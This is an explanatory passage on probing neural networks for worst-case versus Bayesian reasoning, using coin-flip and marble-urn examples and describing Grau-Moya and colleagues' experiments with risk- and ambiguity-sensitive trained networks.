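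Kinks can also have other causes. The networks that Ehrlich and colleagues studied use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network can compute a minimum exactly, since min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a), but it can also have kinks in almost anything else it computes, so a kink's location is better evidence than its existence. In the coin example, kinks should appear at c = 1 and c = 11/3, and they should move when we change the offsets.

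Edits don't always work, even when the beliefs are known. Ehrlich and colleagues found that the directions that best revealed a belief were sometimes poor for changing it. For loops containing one type of process, the edits moved the output less of the way to its target, and one moved it further away. The researchers don't know why. Anyone testing for worst-case reasoning should therefore first deliberately train networks to follow each rule, and check that edits can be used to tell those networks apart.

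### What training rewards

A language model is first trained to minimise log loss on text, which rewards averaging. Suppose half the training records come from coins with a 1/4 chance of heads and half from coins with a 3/4 chance. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the forecast for heads with the lowest expected loss is 0.749. If a network output the worst-case value of 0.25 instead, its expected loss would be 0.79 bits higher on each such forecast, so training would push it away from that answer.

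Training against the worst case doesn't necessarily produce a different kind of network, because the minimax forecaster is a mixture, and one maximin policy for guessing tosses is to guess whichever side has come up more often. A network that follows this policy has to track the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, just as a Bayesian does. To get the behaviour of a pointwise learner, we would have to let an adversary choose a new chance of heads after every toss.

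A network that does ordinary Bayesian averaging can also choose like someone who dislikes unknown odds if it has learned people's usual answers to Ellsberg's problems from text.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to depart from Bayesian behaviour. They started from the result that a network with memory, trained for average reward on many related tasks, comes to behave like a Bayesian, whether or not it computes a posterior internally. They then changed the experiences the networks learned from.

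Researchers made networks sensitive to risk by training them in an environment that multiplies the normal probability of each outcome by e^(βV), where V is the network's own estimate of the outcome's value, and then rescales the probabilities. If β is negative, good outcomes become rarer. With β = −1, the trained networks usually chose an urn with a guaranteed payoff over a risky one.

If the coin is fair and β = −ln 3, this method gives a 1/4 chance to whichever side the network bets on. A network trained this way would value each bet at 1/4 and prefer a sure 2/5 to either bet, like the maximin learner with the interval [1/4, 3/4]. But the network would only be averaging over the outcomes it had seen. An investigator might find no interval inside it, because the pessimism came from the training environment.

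To make a network sensitive to unknown odds, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several networks separately on urns with white, green and red marbles. These networks gave similar values to urns with familiar colours but different values to urns with unfamiliar ones. A further network, the top policy, took the average and spread of these values as input and learned to choose between urns, some of which contained blue marbles, a colour absent from the other networks' training.

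The researchers then tested the whole system with yellow marbles, which were new to every network. The top policy avoided urns with yellow marbles if the blue marbles had brought losses, and sought out those urns if the blue marbles had brought gains. Networks that moved around a grid collecting marbles learned the same two responses to a new colour.

This system has several component valuations, like a credal-set learner, but it doesn't have to take the lowest. An investigator could test this by spreading the valuations further apart without changing their equal-weight average. The minimum would fall, but the top policy might value the urn more or less than before, depending on what happened with the blue marbles.
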